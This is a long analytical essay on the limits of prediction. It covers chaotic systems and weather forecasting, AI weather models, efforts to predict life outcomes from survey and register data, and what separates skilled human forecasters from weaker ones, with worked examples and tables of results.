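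This count may be too pessimistic. Einstein had one anomalous orbit and took most of what he needed from the rest of physics. A very capable reasoner might likewise learn about coups from strikes, boardroom fights and court intrigues, which are much more common. Historians already reason by analogy this way, with mixed results. But nobody has shown that politics follows patterns as stable as physical laws, and without such patterns the extra examples would mislead as often as they helped.

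Other human events, such as loan defaults, school results and evictions, happen in large numbers and under fairly stable conditions, so they resemble the X-rays much more closely than wars do. If records of human life contain a great deal that experts have missed, a better reasoner should find it first in the records of these events.

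## What does chaos put beyond the reach of any intelligence?

The future can be unpredictable even when the laws are fixed and data is plentiful. The air follows the same physics every day, and meteorologists have decades of detailed records, but nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon two months from now. The usual explanation is that the atmosphere is chaotic, which means small differences in its starting state grow exponentially.

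In a 2023 essay published by AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argued that chaos puts a low ceiling on what any intelligence can predict. They were responding to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that a vast enough intellect could calculate the whole future if it knew every force and the position of everything in nature. Heninger and Johnson imagine a superintelligence with unlimited memory and computing power, bound only by the laws of physics, so any ceiling they find applies to weaker systems too. It would still have to start from measurements, which always have some error, and in a chaotic system that error grows until the forecast is useless.

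### The pinball calculation

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) reduces a pinball machine to three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 centimetres. The board is flat and frictionless, and the ball loses no speed when it hits a disk. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

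Two shots that travel in parallel, a tiny distance d apart, hit the curved disk at points where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. The bounce doubles this difference, so the two paths leave the disk at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's numbers, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

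Suppose the launcher can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Twelve bounces multiply that error by 5¹², to about 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk squarely or miss it. A cleverer player would do no better, because the geometry is easy and only a more exact starting position would help.

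Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would allow a more accurate launch, although Heninger says it rules one out. The principle limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, but this matters less for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle alone would allow an error of roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even so, improving the launch ten-million-fold adds only ten more predictable bounces. Heninger also treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is 2.7 centimetres wide, which leaves its centre less room to travel between the disks. The uncertainty then grows by a factor of about three per head-on bounce, and the limit for an atom-sized launch error rises from 12 bounces to about 18. The exact number depends on the assumptions, but no reasonable choice brings it anywhere near 100.

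### What a longer forecast costs

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If an error grows exponentially at a rate λ, then after a time t it is e^(λt) times its initial size. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

For the pinball, λ is ln 5 per bounce, and an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres takes 11.9 bounces to reach 2 centimetres.

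Because the forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of precision, extending it takes large gains in accuracy. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would then add ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 days, to the horizon. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more accurate than the original.

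A more intelligent forecaster could combine the same instrument readings more cleverly and so start with a smaller error. She might also have a better model of how the system changes (the formula assumes a perfect one). But once her model is perfect and she has used the readings fully, only more information can improve her prediction.

### Why Lorenz thought the weather was worse

According to this formula, a forecaster can predict as far ahead as she likes if her measurements are precise enough. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is an exception, with a horizon that no improvement in measurement can extend.

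His reason was that small motions of the air change faster than large ones. A thundercloud can form within an hour, while a storm system a thousand kilometres across takes days to develop. An error in the forecast of small motions grows quickly and spreads to somewhat larger ones, then to still larger ones. Finer measurements add a step at the start of this chain, but each added step takes less time than the one after it.

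Suppose an error in features 500 kilometres across takes one day to spread to features twice that size. In the kind of turbulence that has a finite prediction horizon, halving the size of the features multiplies the time by about 0.63, so the step from 250 to 500 kilometres takes 15 hours and the step from 125 to 250 takes about nine and a half. Infinitely many such steps add up to only 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.7 days. Instruments that could resolve features of 30 kilometres would already provide 2.4 of those days. In reality the steps end at about a millimetre, because the air's viscosity smooths out smaller motions, but errors at that scale grow so fast that finer measurement would extend the forecast by only seconds.

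How quickly the steps shrink depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions. Sun and Zhang, in *A New Theoretical Framework for Understanding Multiscale Atmospheric Predictability*, connect this energy spectrum to the growth of forecast errors. Among weather systems thousands of kilometres across, energy falls so steeply with decreasing size that each halving adds about as much forecast time as the last, as in the ordinary formula. Lorenz's shrinking steps begin at smaller scales.

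Meteorologists still argue over how firmly Lorenz established his limit. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* quotes the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel saying that Lorenz "proved" it. But Lorenz used simplified equations, and nobody has proved the same result for the full equations of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, cite critics who note that his 1969 model left out the processes that create and weaken large storms. They also trace the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days.

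### Separating a bad start from a bad model

Weather is unusually useful for this debate because researchers can vary the two sources of forecast error, the starting state and the model, separately. The starting state roughly corresponds to the forecaster's information about today's weather, and the model to the forecaster's reasoning. In an "identical-twin" experiment, researchers run one model twice from slightly different starting states and treat the first run as the real weather. The second run is then a forecast made with a perfect model, so all of its error comes from the starting state.

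Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran twin experiments with an American global model that uses cells 3 kilometres wide. They also ran sets of forecasts with the 9-kilometre model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They found that cutting today's starting error to a tenth would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. WeatherNation's *Predictability Limit* (2019) says reliable forecasts then reached nine to ten days ahead, which leaves room for improvement of about five days. Other twin experiments that Vonich and Hakim review give somewhat longer limits, with errors levelling off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

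These limits come from a simulated atmosphere, and they apply to the real one only if errors grow in the model as they do in nature. If they are about right, a superintelligence could not forecast a particular day's weather in London a month ahead, even with far better instruments than today's. With today's instruments, it would gain less than the five days Zhang and colleagues estimate, because their figure assumes much more accurate initial conditions.

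### AI models without the butterfly effect

Meteorologists once doubted that anyone could forecast the weather by learning from past data alone. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall one estimate that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks learn how the weather changes from one moment to the next, and they can apply what they learn in one region to similar events elsewhere. They needed only about 40 years of data. According to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, such models have beaten the best physics-based ones at forecasts of up to ten days. This is a warning for those who argue that prediction is limited by information,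 because the apparent shortage of data was a limit of one forecasting method.

We cannot yet use the same models to find the ultimate limit of prediction, because very small errors grow too slowly in them. In *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, with ICON, a German physics-based model. They ran each model with initial errors of today's size and again with errors a thousand times smaller. In ICON the smaller errors grew extremely fast at first, as Lorenz's argument predicts. In Pangu they grew at about the same rate as the larger ones, doubling roughly once a day. If that were right, every thousandfold reduction in the initial errors would extend forecasts by another ten days, without end. Selz and Craig concluded that AI models give a false impression of unlimited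 predictability.

This flaw matters little for everyday forecasts. Saima May Sidik explains in *Eos* that measurement errors are still so large that the rapid growth of tiny errors does not yet limit forecasts. But the flaw would matter a great deal to anyone who used an AI model to estimate the limit of predictability.

Newer models have not clearly fixed the problem. Chen and colleagues tested four that produce a range of possible forecasts, running each 50 times from the same day in June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales as they should. Only NeuralGCM began with small enough errors at a scale of 400 kilometres to show whether they would grow rapidly there, and they did not. A single starting date is weak evidence, but the result agrees with the earlier ones.

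Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast them well but lacked the butterfly effect. The same kind of network trained on all the variables at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

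They found a similar pattern in four published versions of Pangu. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps gave them for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. Part of this difference may arise simply because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, and each step can add an error. Still, the toy atmosphere makes it plausible that AI models forecast large weather systems well partly because they estimate the average effect of small motions without tracking them.

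If so, more detailed evidence can make a forecast worse when the forecaster handles the detail badly. An ideal reasoner would never have this problem, because she could ignore any detail that did not help.

### A month ahead, with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim have challenged the two-week limit using GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, and ERA5, a historical record of the weather. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast and compared it with the actual weather over the following two weeks. They then worked backwards through the model to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast, and repeated the process many times.

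At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than ordinary ones, and each of the 732 improved by at least 77%. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of later weather, useful skill lasted 27.5 days. At day 15, these forecasts were about as accurate as ordinary ones at day 5.

But nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather. Vonich and Hakim accept this and claim only that such starting states exist. The millions of tiny changes to the starting state may also have encoded information about the outcome that compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. If the changes only corrected errors in the record of the day's weather, they should help any good model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu, its error at day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% for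 GraphCast. Pangu could not use all of the adjusted data, which explains some of the difference.

In November 2026 they published a further test that weakened their own case. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each ten-day stretch of weather. This worked almost as well:

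| What they adjusted to fit the later weather | Average reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting state only | 79% |
| Model only | 76% |
| Both together | 80% |
| A separate change to the model for each day | 87% |

Fitting only 1,536 of GraphCast's adjustable parameters, or 0.004% of them, reduced its forecast error at day ten by 71%. If two such different corrections fit the past almost equally well, we can't tell from the fit which one is right.

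Vonich and Hakim then used Pangu to check each change to the starting state. They kept a change only if it improved the forecasts of both models, and otherwise tried changing GraphCast. The resulting starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu's by 21%, a much smaller gap between the models than before. These changes are more likely to be real corrections to the recorded weather, although both models learned from ERA5 and could share its errors. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere. Researchers can separate errors in the starting state from errors in the model in a simulation, where they know the true weather, but they cannot yet do so cleanly for the real atmosphere, even with the full record of what happened next.

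### Averages last longer than details

Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Paris on a given afternoon next July, but they can be confident that July will be warmer than January, because the seasons depend on the Earth's tilt rather than the exact path of each gust of wind. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligence might find patterns in them that people have missed.

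AI systems are already improving forecasts of this kind. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched ECMWF's physics-based forecasts and beat them on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *A Physics-Guided AI Cascaded Corrector Model Significantly Extends Madden-Julian Oscillation Prediction Skill* (2025) describes an AI system that corrects forecasts of this oscillation, a large pattern of tropical weather that drifts slowly eastward and affects storms and heatwaves worldwide. The system extended the useful forecasts of three existing systems by two to eight days. Since it did this by correcting their output, those forecasts had been partly limited by capability.

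*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) used one AI model to simulate more than 10,000 years of weather and trained another on the result, because the real record covers only a few decades. After being adapted to real conditions, the second model was about as accurate as ECMWF's system at forecasts several weeks ahead, and it improved with more simulated years. The simulated years added no facts about the real atmosphere, but they made what the first model had learned easier to use.

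AI weather models can also fail in long simulations. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some produced impossible values, drifted away from a realistic climate or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable models continued to generate varied weather that depended on their starting conditions.

Heninger and Johnson point out that averages are not always predictable either. In some chaotic systems the long-run pattern changes unpredictably, and others can settle into one of several patterns depending on how they start. Human history might be like this. A forecaster in 1910 who relied on the average number of wars per decade would have been badly misled about the next decade.

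### From pinballs to people

Nobody has shown, though, that elections or wars behave like pinballs or the atmosphere. The horizon formula requires a growth rate for small errors, and no one has measured one for politics. Many differences in social life fade instead of growing. The same election can also be extremely sensitive to small events in one state and barely affected by them in another. In the US presidential election of 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million, so a rainstorm over the right counties might have changed the result. Al Gore won New York that year by 1.7 million votes, a margin no rainstorm would have overturned.

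Heninger and Johnson ask whether chaos in the brain makes people unpredictable. They report that single neurons and small networks can behave chaotically in some conditions but not in others. They say it is at least partly unsolved whether whole brains magnify atomic uncertainties into different decisions. They think it likely that some important human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, which could make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. Critics reply that an agent can often steer or avoid chaotic situations instead of predicting them. And even if the exact firing of a commuter's neurons is unpredictable, one can still predict with confidence that she will go to work on Monday.

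Chaos is therefore a good reason to expect some long-range political forecasts to fail, but it doesn't let us work out which ones or how soon. Meteorologists can simulate the atmosphere twice from nearly the same starting state and watch the two runs diverge. No one has a model of a society good enough to do that, so evidence about how predictable people are has to come from trying to predict what they do.

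## How predictable are human lives and social outcomes from rich data?

Social scientists have tested how well rich data predicts the lives of ordinary families by withholding what happened to them and asking other researchers to predict it. The best-known test, the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, used a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Interviewers had questioned the mothers, fathers and teachers, and later the children, and had tested the children's vocabulary and reading. Competitors received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*).

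The competitors had to predict six things about each family when the child was 15. Two were the child's grade point average (GPA) and "grit", a measure of perseverance. The others were whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it had suffered, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The teams saw the answers for half of the families and predicted them for the rest. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. Their task was easier than real forecasting because they could learn from other families whose children had already turned 15.

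The organisers scored the entries by R², which compares a set of predictions with the crude alternative of predicting the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average)

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average. For a yes-or-no outcome, the squared error is the Brier score. In the earlier example of bills in a parliament, the forecaster who reads the newspaper's count correctly has an R² of 1 − 0.21/0.25, or 0.16. If she also sees the private count, her R² rises to 0.64.

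*The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) gives the best R² for each outcome. The right-hand column shows the equivalent reduction in typical (root-mean-square) error.

| Outcome at age 15 | Best R² | Reduction in typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Material hardship | 0.23 | 12% |
| GPA | 0.19 | 10% |
| Grit | 0.06 | 3% |
| Eviction | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Job training | 0.05 | 2.5% |
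| Layoff | 0.03 | 1.5% |

A low R² does not make a prediction useless, especially for a rare event. Suppose half of all families have a 2% risk of eviction and the other half have a 10% risk. Predictions based on knowing which half each family was in would have an R² of only 0.03, but a charity that focused on the higher-risk half could reach five out of six of the families who would be evicted.

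The complicated methods added little, however. The organisers tried a model with just four variables that an expert had chosen: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. The best entries were only somewhat better than this model, and many were worse.

### Why did 160 teams fail alike?

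Salganik and colleagues found that even the two most dissimilar entries for an outcome were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. The size of an error depended heavily on the family and only weakly on the technique. Combining the entries, which helps when forecasters make different mistakes, brought no substantial improvement. If the teams had failed through lack of skill, one might expect their errors to differ more, because a team that made poor use of the teachers' answers should go wrong on different children from a team that made poor use of the fathers'. The similar errors are consistent with the teams having reached the information limit.

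But the teams' predictions would also be similar if they had all missed the same signal. If a forecaster can find little to distinguish one child from another, she can keep her squared error low by predicting something near the average for everyone. If every team does this, their predictions will be similar, and they will all miss the children with unusually high or low grades, who were in fact among the hardest to predict. So the agreement shows that the teams found little signal, but not how much there was to find.

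The teams also shared handicaps. They had only 2,121 families to learn from, about one for every six variables, and their tools overlapped. *Winning Models for Grade Point Average, Grit, and Layoff* (2019) describes an entry that combined a random forest, an elastic net and gradient-boosted trees, all standard methods. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) considers whether lives are inherently unpredictable over six years, but it also points out that many values were missing because some families skipped questions or left the study.

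In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes were unusually hard to predict. They predicted 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the model they selected did no better than predicting the average. The selected models improved on a single-variable regression by a median of 0.01 in R².

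Some outcomes were much more predictable. R² reached 0.63 for whether the caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. These outcomes mostly persist over time, so a simple rule can predict them. For height, a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well as the best of the thousands of models. The new results make it unlikely that the Challenge happened to pick six unusually hard outcomes. But Cantrell and colleagues had no more families to learn from than the original teams, and they deliberately used similar methods, so they did not test the newest ones.

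### What the survey had missed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families to find out where the errors had come from. They deliberately included many children whose grades the best entry had predicted badly. The lead interviewers did not know the children's real or predicted grades.

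For a girl called Bella in the study, the best entry predicted a GPA of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4, but she reported 1.50. After the last survey the teams could use, her father had died unexpectedly and her mother had become depressed. A boy called Charles reported 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and for that one term he had done his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother stopped this, and his grades recovered.

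The survey had missed other relevant facts that existed by age nine. Lola did better than predicted, with a GPA of 3.75 instead of 3.04. While her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour had got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents had helped house her. Hennessey did worse than predicted, with a GPA of 1.25 instead of 2.71. In the survey, she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

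These explanations are persuasive partly because we already know the outcome. Other children lose a father and keep their grades up, and we can't estimate how often from 40 interviews. The things that mattered were often peculiar to each child, and Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

They split the expected squared error into irreducible error and "learning error", much as the Brier score is split. Learning error, which corresponds to the capability shortfall, is the distance between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for children with the same value on every variable.

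Part of the learning error, though, comes from missing information rather than a lack of intelligence. Even if each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be about 10³⁸⁹⁶ combinations, so no two children in the data are identical, and a model has to estimate the average outcome for each combination from children who are merely similar. A perfect reasoner with the same 2,121 families would have to estimate it too, just as Solomonoff's ideal method makes errors while it is still learning. The missing information is about how lives generally go, not about one particular child, and data on more families would reduce this error. Nobody knows how much of the 81% of the variance in grades that the best entry failed to explain is irreducible error, how much is unavoidable learning error, and how much is bad reasoning.

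Lundberg and colleagues point out that adding variables can reduce irreducible error, but may also make a model's predictions worse, because the model has more to learn from the same number of children.

*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) objects that, with different information, life trajectories may one day be trivial to predict. This is speculative. A survey that asked about the health of Bella's father might have raised the estimated chance that he would die, but it would hardly have revealed that he would die before she turned 15.

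### Luck on Twitter

Social media provides far more cases than any survey of families. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict the size of cascades on Twitter, meaning how far a post would spread as users shared it. Their model used data on the users, the content and the past spread of identical content, but explained less than half of the variance in cascade size. An earlier model by Bakshy and colleagues had explained about a third, and Martin and colleagues say their success relied heavily on unusually informative data.

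They used only information that existed before each cascade began. Predictions made after a cascade has started are generally much better, because posts that do well early tend to keep doing well. The early reposts, like Bella's father's death, are information that nobody had at the start.

To estimate how well anyone could predict the spread of posts, Martin and colleagues simulated posts spreading at random through an artificial network similar to Twitter. A forecaster who knew the system perfectly could predict much better than any real model had, provided the posts were all about equally appealing. The best possible accuracy fell substantially if the forecaster made even small errors in judging a post's appeal, or if the posts differed slightly in appeal. Martin and colleagues concluded that the realistic limit is probably close to the accuracy they had already achieved.

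The simulation makes it plausible that small uncertainties matter a great deal, but it can't establish where the limit for Twitter lies, because Martin and colleagues built chance into the simulated sharing. Whether a real user shares a post depends on what else she has read that day and who is watching, some of which might be observable. Martin and colleagues also note that the model by Bakshy and colleagues was very well calibrated and take this as a sign that its remaining errors were partly due to luck, but good calibration is only weak evidence of that.

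### Larger records and newer models

Denmark keeps registers of its residents' jobs, incomes and medical diagnoses. In *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), Germans Savcisens and colleagues used these registers to train life2vec, a transformer that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. They tested the model on people aged 35 to 65, half of whom died within four years, and it identified who would die about 78% of the time. It did about 11% better than the next best method.

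The rival methods used the same registers, so this improvement came from a better model. But the model also needed the registers, because a transformer trained from scratch needs data on a very large number of lives. Death may also be easier to predict than school grades, since it often follows illness, which the registers record.

A Dutch competition compared data and methods more directly. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report how 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some trained models on register data for about 4 million people. Others used a survey that had known outcomes for only 987 people but asked about their values, relationships and whether they intended to have children. The organisers scored both groups by F1,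 which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a model identifies most of the people who had a child and few who did not.

| Prediction method | Data | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age and partnership | Registers | 0.19 |
| life2vec, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
| Language model, adapted to the task | Registers | 0.57 |
| Best ensemble of decision trees | Registers | 0.59 |
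| Stated intention to have a child | Survey | 0.64 |
| Best ensemble of decision trees | Survey | 0.76 |

The two sources are not quite comparable, because 22% of the survey group had a child and only 15% of the register group did. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model scored 0.63, only a little above the best register model. When they ran both models on the same 395 people, the survey model had the smaller squared error. Survey answers from a thousand people were therefore at least as useful for prediction as register data on 4 million. When the researchers retrained two leading survey models without the question about intentions, the scores dropped substantially.

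The size of the registers mattered surprisingly little. The best register model still scored 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's, and training it on more than 100,000 people helped little. Adding its predictions to the survey model raised the score from 0.63 to 0.68 among people with data from both sources. The registers evidently held some information that the survey lacked, as well as more training examples.

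Even someone who knew exactly who wanted a child could not predict every birth, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which everyone with a partner either wanted a child and began trying at once, or did not want one. Chance determined how long conception took, whether a pregnancy succeeded and whether contraception failed. Under these assumptions, the best possible F1 for the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception. On these figures, biological chance accounts for between a quarter and somewhat more than half of the gap between the best survey model and a perfect score.

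This ceiling could be too low, since better medical data might reveal some of what the simulation treats as chance. But Sivak and colleagues think it is probably too high, because people also change their minds, separate and lose jobs.

Language models may help most when there are records of only a few people's lives to learn from. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a language model trained on survey records of about 65,000 people outperformed traditional models on 18 kinds of task. It was a better model, but it also had more evidence, because it had already been trained on a vast amount of text about careers, marriages and illnesses, which a conventional statistical model starts without. In medicine, Artem Shmatko and colleagues reported in 2025 that one transformer could forecast the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as accurately as existing models built for single diseases.

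The clearest case of greater capability improving prediction comes from the laboratory. Also in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues adapted a language model, which they called Centaur, to more than 10 million choices that some 60,000 people had made in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than established psychological models did. The amount of data helped, but psychologists had studied many of these experiments for years without finding all the regularities in them. Still, predicting a person's next choice in a controlled experiment is very different from predicting her grades six years later.

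### What a plateau can show

When many methods level off at the same accuracy, this bounds what known methods can extract from one dataset, but not what the evidence contains. If the 160 teams had instead tried to predict the next bit from a cryptographic random-number generator, they would all have made nearly identical guesses and scored an R² of about zero. Averaging the guesses would not have helped, even though the evidence determined every answer. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024), which set out the plan for the Dutch competition, accordingly claims only that such a contest reveals the "current limits of predictability for a given dataset".

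The plateau in protein structure prediction before AlphaFold was misleading, but Anfinsen's experiments had already given biologists good reason to believe that a protein's sequence determines its structure. No comparable experiment suggests that a survey of a child at nine contains enough information to predict the child's grades at 15. The interviews suggest that it doesn't, because they uncovered events that happened after the survey and facts that it never recorded.

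A plateau is also more convincing evidence of an information limit when the methods differ. In the Dutch contest, decision trees, a transformer and a language model scored within 0.02 of each other on the registers, which is stronger evidence than 160 teams using similar tools. But language models have become far more capable since the contest in 2024. If the newer ones stopped at the same score, the case for an information limit would be even stronger.

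Most of the error in predictions from the Fragile Families data is more likely due to missing information than to limited intelligence. A superintelligence with the same file would probably predict grades with an R² above 0.19, perhaps by using what it knew about other children, but it probably could not have foreseen a move to the basement.

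## What makes some human forecasters better than others?

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge all made much the same mistakes, but some people who forecast world events are far more accurate than others who can read the same newspapers. They also stay more accurate year after year. This gap suggests that the weaker forecasters are less capable, provided that everyone had the same evidence.

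The best data come from four tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran between 2011 and 2015. IARPA funded five university teams to estimate probabilities for questions such as who would become president of Russia in 2012, or whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), all the teams worked on the same questions, with horizons from a few weeks to several months. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won by a wide margin every year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts about more than 500 events. They could change a forecast on any day, and the organisers averaged the scores over days as well as questions, so noticing relevant news early improved a forecaster's score.

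Mellers and Tetlock also ran experiments within the tournaments. They gave randomly chosen volunteers a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which taught them to start from similar past cases, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. They randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams that debated their forecasts online. Each year they named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together in elite teams the next year.

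Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that the superforecasters' accuracy did not fall back towards the average, as it would have if they had merely been lucky. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year had a correlation of 0.65 with accuracy in the next. The elite teams probably helped their members stay on top, so the superforecasters' consistency is not a pure measure of individual talent.

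### How large is the advantage?

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) compared superforecasters with untrained volunteers who worked alone. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.08 on 140 questions 30 days before the outcome, and the volunteers averaged 0.19.

Only about a fifth of these questions ended in a change from the status quo, so someone who gave every change a 20% chance, without reading any news, would have scored about 0.16. The untrained volunteers could read whatever they liked and still did worse, which is a clear shortfall in capability. The comparison is slightly unfair to them because nobody knew the exact proportion in advance, but even someone who said 10% or 30% every time would have scored about 0.17.

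The superforecasters had half the error of the 20% rule, which amounts to an R² of about 0.5. The best R² for school grades in the Fragile Families Challenge was 0.19, though participants were predicting six years ahead instead of 30 days.

Superforecasters also seem to make meaningful distinctions between probabilities such as 62% and 70%. Rounding their forecasts to the nearest 10% made them significantly less accurate, which would not have happened if the finer distinctions had been arbitrary.

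But superforecasters may have used better evidence than everyone else. Mellers and colleagues found that better forecasters scored higher on intelligence tests, knew more about politics and were more willing to change their minds. The behaviour that best predicted accuracy was how often a forecaster updated her forecasts. Someone who updates often has probably also checked the news more often, so part of her advantage may come from facts that a less diligent volunteer could have looked up but didn't.

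### Bias, information and noise

Satopää and colleagues used a statistical model called BIN, for bias, information and noise, to try to work out where the superforecasters' advantage comes from. They explain the terms with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no evidence, she should say 25%.

If she learns how the first toss landed, she will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts will then tend to be higher when two heads come up, and this tendency is information. If she has no evidence but wrongly believes that the coin lands on heads 60% of the time, she will say 36%, which is bias because it is too high on average. If someone tells her the result of an unrelated toss and she mistakes it for the first one, she will again say 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise because it has nothing to do with the outcome.

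More exactly, information is the covariance between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how much they vary together. Noise is whatever variance in the forecasts is left over, and bias is the average forecast minus the actual frequency of the event. If B is the Brier score of someone who always states that frequency, then expanding the squared error gives

expected Brier score = B − information + noise + bias²

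In the coin game, B is 0.1875. Knowing the first toss improves the score by 0.0625, while believing the irrelevant toss makes it worse by the same amount. The false belief about the coin costs 0.012. (BIN itself measures the three components on an unbounded scale that underlies the probabilities. This makes bias and noise easier to separate, but the components no longer add up so neatly.)

The earlier example of bills in a parliament shows that "information" has an unusual meaning here. None of the forecasters in that example is biased, and B is 0.25.

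| Forecast | Evidence | Information | Noise | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | Newspaper count | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | Newspaper count | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70% or 30% | Newspaper count | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% or 10% | Both counts | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |

Three of these people read the same newspaper but have different amounts of information. The man who always says 50% has none because he ignores what he reads. The woman who overreacts has twice as much as the colleague who reads the count correctly, because her bolder forecasts vary more with the outcomes, but the noise in them cancels the benefit. Information in this sense depends on finding and using evidence as well as having it. A forecaster could increase it by getting a new source or by reading an old one more intelligently.

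Satopää and colleagues deliberately count overconfidence as noise and reserve "bias" for forecasts that are too high or too low on average. The woman who overreacts is therefore noisy by their definition, even though she says 90% every time the count looks favourable.

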